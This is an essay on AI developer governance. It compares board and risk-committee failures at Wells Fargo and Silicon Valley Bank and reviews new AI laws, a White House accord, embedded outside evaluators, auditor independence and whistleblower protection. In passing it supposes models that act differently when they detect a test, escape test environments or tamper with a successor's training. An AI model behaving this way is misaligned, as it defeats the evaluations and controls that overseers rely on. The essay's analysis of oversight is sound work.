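Boeing's board allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Wells Fargo's board had a risk committee, but the bank still pushed thousands of workers into opening as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million.

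Wells Fargo had fired 5,300 employees over its sales practices in five years, or about four every working day. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the bank's directors say they learned this only when regulators announced the penalty.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes an investigation led by four independent directors, for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors put much of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, they found that she disliked hearing negative information, tried to block staff from escalating investigations, and kept the number of dismissals from the board. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings,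 according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

On this account, the directors mainly lacked information and a source of it independent of Tolstedt, who could obstruct reports about her own division. They had enough authority to act. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that, after the scandal became public, the board took actions over executives' pay totaling more than $180 million. The directors could also have used their authority to demand changes in the branches years earlier.

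However, this account suits the directors because it makes them look deceived rather than inattentive. One of the four, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's risk committee, according to a California State Assembly document. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the report an example of "nominally 'independent'" analysis. Even if Tolstedt withheld the number, the risk committee could have asked how many people the bank was firing, and why.

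### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), when rates started to rise, the bank removed its hedges, the contracts that would have limited its losses. Customers then withdrew about $42 billion in 44 hours.

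Silicon Valley Bank had no full chief risk officer for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta gave up the role on 29 April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), and her successor started in December. The Virginia Bankers Association points out that the law still required a bank of its size to have both a chief risk officer and a risk committee.

The vacancy is a clear failure of durability, but it probably did not cause the collapse by itself. The bank had bought securities heavily while rates were low, before Izurieta stepped down. A successor appointed in May 2022 might have objected to removing the hedges, but could not have undone those purchases without taking losses.

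Directors also had more warning than at Wells Fargo. The risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, Banking Dive reports. Banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's study averaged about five a year, so the committee would have looked unusually active by their measure, on which a bank scores higher for frequent meetings.

Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes supervisory documents, released by the Federal Reserve, that describe weak independence and authority in the bank's risk and audit functions. The risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor. The independent risk staff either lacked authority or had not used it effectively. Directors had not sufficiently challenged the risk information they received, and managers' bonuses took little account of poor risk management. A director told supervisors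 in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" but also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners should concentrate on the core financial risks that sank the bank. The same criticism could apply to an audit of an AI developer that makes sound findings about committee mandates but doesn't press managers on whether their most capable model could escape its test environment.

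### What carries over to AI developers

Government supervisors can demand records from banks and order changes, so the banking figures measure what stronger risk management adds at a company that outsiders already examine. At an AI developer with less outside scrutiny, the same staff might achieve more because nobody else is doing the work, or less because managers have no examiner to fear.

Banks can measure many of their risks. Interest rates have risen and fallen many times, so Silicon Valley Bank's staff could estimate what a rise would cost. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Risk staff at an AI developer could therefore misjudge the risks even if they had plenty of authority.

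The bank study also measured harm to stockholders, so a developer whose risks fell mainly on other people could look safe by the same measure.

Even at face value, the estimated effects are modest. If better risk management cut a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe by 13.2%, the largest estimate from the full period, the chance would still be about 0.87%. That estimate comes mostly from banks that already had risk officers, so a developer starting without one might gain more. But the data contain no evidence that a strong risk department can make a reckless company safe.

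The failures at the two banks are more relevant to AI developers than the percentages are, because they came from how people behave around a powerful manager rather than from anything specific to lending. Wells Fargo's directors needed a way to learn the number of dismissals without relying on Tolstedt. An AI developer's board could get a monthly count, taken directly from the company's logs, of unapproved model runs, escapes from test environments and overruled safety recommendations. Teams might respond by classifying incidents more leniently, so internal auditors would have to check the count.

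Silicon Valley Bank's example is a reason for directors to plan for vacancies and to judge the performance of the heads of risk and internal audit themselves, using the views of people who work with them and not only the chief executive's. If Anthropic had no Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive could end up judging the safeguards alone. A company can prevent this by naming a deputy in advance who takes over with full powers, and by holding any release that needs the officer's agreement until one of them is available.

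Growth may be the hardest problem. Anthropic earned about half of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 in the third quarter, so controls that were adequate in January could be far too small by autumn. A board could require spending on risk staff and internal audit to rise with the computing power the company uses. That would protect their budgets, but the risk and audit teams would still have to compete with the company's research teams for the same few specialists.

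## Meeting legal duties and letting outsiders verify the arrangement

A developer whose risk staff can't keep up with its growth may not be breaking any rule, because company law lets the board decide how much checking is enough. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to limit that discretion, mostly by requiring developers to write down how they control dangerous models and to follow what they wrote.

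### What the new laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over a model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the detail on internal governance. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

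A signatory must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- oversight, for example to a committee of the board
- ownership, for example to the managers who run research and products
- support and monitoring, for example to a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products
- assurance, for example to a head of internal audit or an outside assessor.

This is the three lines model with the board above the three lines. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the code gives examples of structures and doesn't require a particular one, so a company could comply with a fairly weak committee.

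The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which includes the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

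| Instrument | What it requires of internal governance | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Signatories assign the four responsibilities and fund them | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Describe the governance practices in a public framework, and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
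| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million that a two-month delay might cost, so the American penalties alone would not persuade a board to wait. The European penalty might, because 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. The American laws influence boards more through the directors' duty to monitor legal compliance, which now extends to the safety framework, than through fines.

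A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not stop a company from dropping a commitment like Anthropic's pledge to pause.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Two California bills address who is fit to carry out such audits. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier. The original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

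### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

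The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both.

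Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no federal agency supervising compliance and no certification process. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

The government has since set some dates for these promises. Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the resulting timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire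 an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start without an agreed standard to test against. A company could also meet the whole timetable with just a small audit contract and one short committee meeting.

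Even so, the fourth layer could have legal consequences that the accord lacks. Once an outside auditor has told a board committee about a serious fault, the directors can no longer claim they didn't know, which would weaken their defence if stockholders sued them for failing to monitor the company. A listed company that falsely told investors it was complying could also face a securities suit.

### What an outside auditor adds

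Internal auditors report to the board, and the public doesn't normally see their work. An outside auditor can publish a conclusion and compare several developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that such auditors check a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to confidential information. They argue that transparency alone is not enough to verify those claims, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

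An audit report is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which provide increasing assurance from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Suppose a developer claims that staff never use a new model before it has passed a safety evaluation. An auditor working at the lowest level might spend a few weeks comparing the approvals for one model with logs the company supplies. If managers had deleted some of the logs, the auditor could easily miss it. An auditor working at the highest level would need to continuously monitor a record of computer use that managers could not alter. Both auditors might report that they had found no breach, but the second auditor's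 report would be much stronger evidence that the developer's claim was true.

The paper's contributors include people from 27 organisations, among them the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Some of these organisations would benefit if developers took the advice. Developers and regulators should therefore have a say in what each level requires, though the potential benefit to contributors does not make the scale less useful.

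#### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside testing itself is not new. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, autonomy and hacking, among other things. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the group argues that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that this has three drawbacks:

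- Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Testing the model doesn't reveal this.
- A model may recognise the test and behave accordingly.

Apollo also has an interest here, because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends. But the attack on Hugging Face, which began in internal testing, supports Apollo's first point.

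### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic started first. On 15 October it announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

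| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | One narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

The right to publish matters most, because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It seems to have softened its position. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

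OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but gave them less access than employees have. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the company will build on the first phase to keep that promise.

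#### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

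The October terms partly answer this because METR can publish without permission, which gives it some power of its own. Ending METR's access after a critical report would also make Anthropic look bad. But Anthropic could still do it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Legal powers don't guarantee forceful supervision either, since the Federal Reserve had powers that METR lacks and still failed to act forcefully enough at Silicon Valley Bank.

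Six people also can't follow everything at a company that trains and releases models as fast as Anthropic does. They would achieve more by verifying a few claims thoroughly, including some that Anthropic had not suggested.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But the first embedded evaluator it named, Faculty, is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. The article also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with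 the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the joint business would still have reason to dislike a damning report.

There is unusually good evidence that this kind of dependence matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit even when the true figures were well above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed four things:

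- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. This is stronger evidence than any of the banking or internal audit studies provide, because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. They introduced the four changes together, so the results don't show which one had the largest effect.

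AI developers could copy some of this by paying into a common fund that hires the evaluators, and by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few groups can do the work and each needs time to learn a company's systems. An alignment test also has no true value that a technician can check with a meter.

Nonprofits that raise their own money avoid the problem of fees, but they still need the developer's permission for access. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raised another question about the accord: who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*)? Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she is not neutral, but accreditation is one plausible answer. It would help more against incompetence than against dependence, since the auditors in Gujarat were also accredited.

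### Employees who know what the board does not

An embedded evaluator can still miss what staff don't mention, and a board committee can receive a false report. In either case, an employee who knows the truth may be the only remaining source. Whether that employee speaks up depends partly on how the company could retaliate.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

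Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. That exception would have helped in a case like the one Mira Murati described, where she doubted the chief executive's account. But quarterly sharing is much too slow for an emergency like the one in July 2026, so an employee with two weeks' warning would do better to go straight to the attorney general.

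Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute covers all employees, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone has broken a law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Now that Anthropic is listed, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety.

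**SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.** That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reproduce a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

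The public record does not show who is right. A company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and an employee may sincerely misjudge what an evaluator is allowed to see. But if staff believe that speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, embedding will reveal much less than its designers hope. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could write these interviews into the evaluator's contract, along with a promise not to punish anyone for what they say in them, and tell every employee about both.

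Money can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten former employees with the loss of stock they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists published them.

### Box-ticking and candour

Critics of mandatory governance expect companies to produce the required documents and carry on as before. The accord's timetable makes this easy, since a company can hire an auditor and convene a committee without giving either anything difficult to do. Silicon Valley Bank had the risk committee the law required, and the committee met often, but the bank still failed. SB 53 is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed a release decision.

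The best reply is to make the duty harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, for instance by requiring auditors to test controls directly and companies to disclose audit findings they have not fixed on time. Formal duties have some value even when a company complies cynically, because they create signed statements that a prosecutor or stockholder can use as evidence if they turn out to be false.

More scrutiny may also make people less honest with one another. An engineer who expects an evaluator to publish the incident log may describe an escape from a test environment as an unexpected network event. Lawyers may advise managers to hold important discussions by telephone. A company might even search less often for dangerous behaviour, to avoid being blamed for hiding what it finds.

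Aviation has a partial solution in a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to it, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, so the system encourages pilots to report near misses without excusing the worst conduct.

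Something similar could work for near misses at AI developers, but hiding the source would be much harder. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one had written a report. The incentive to report would therefore have to come mostly from the waiver of penalties.
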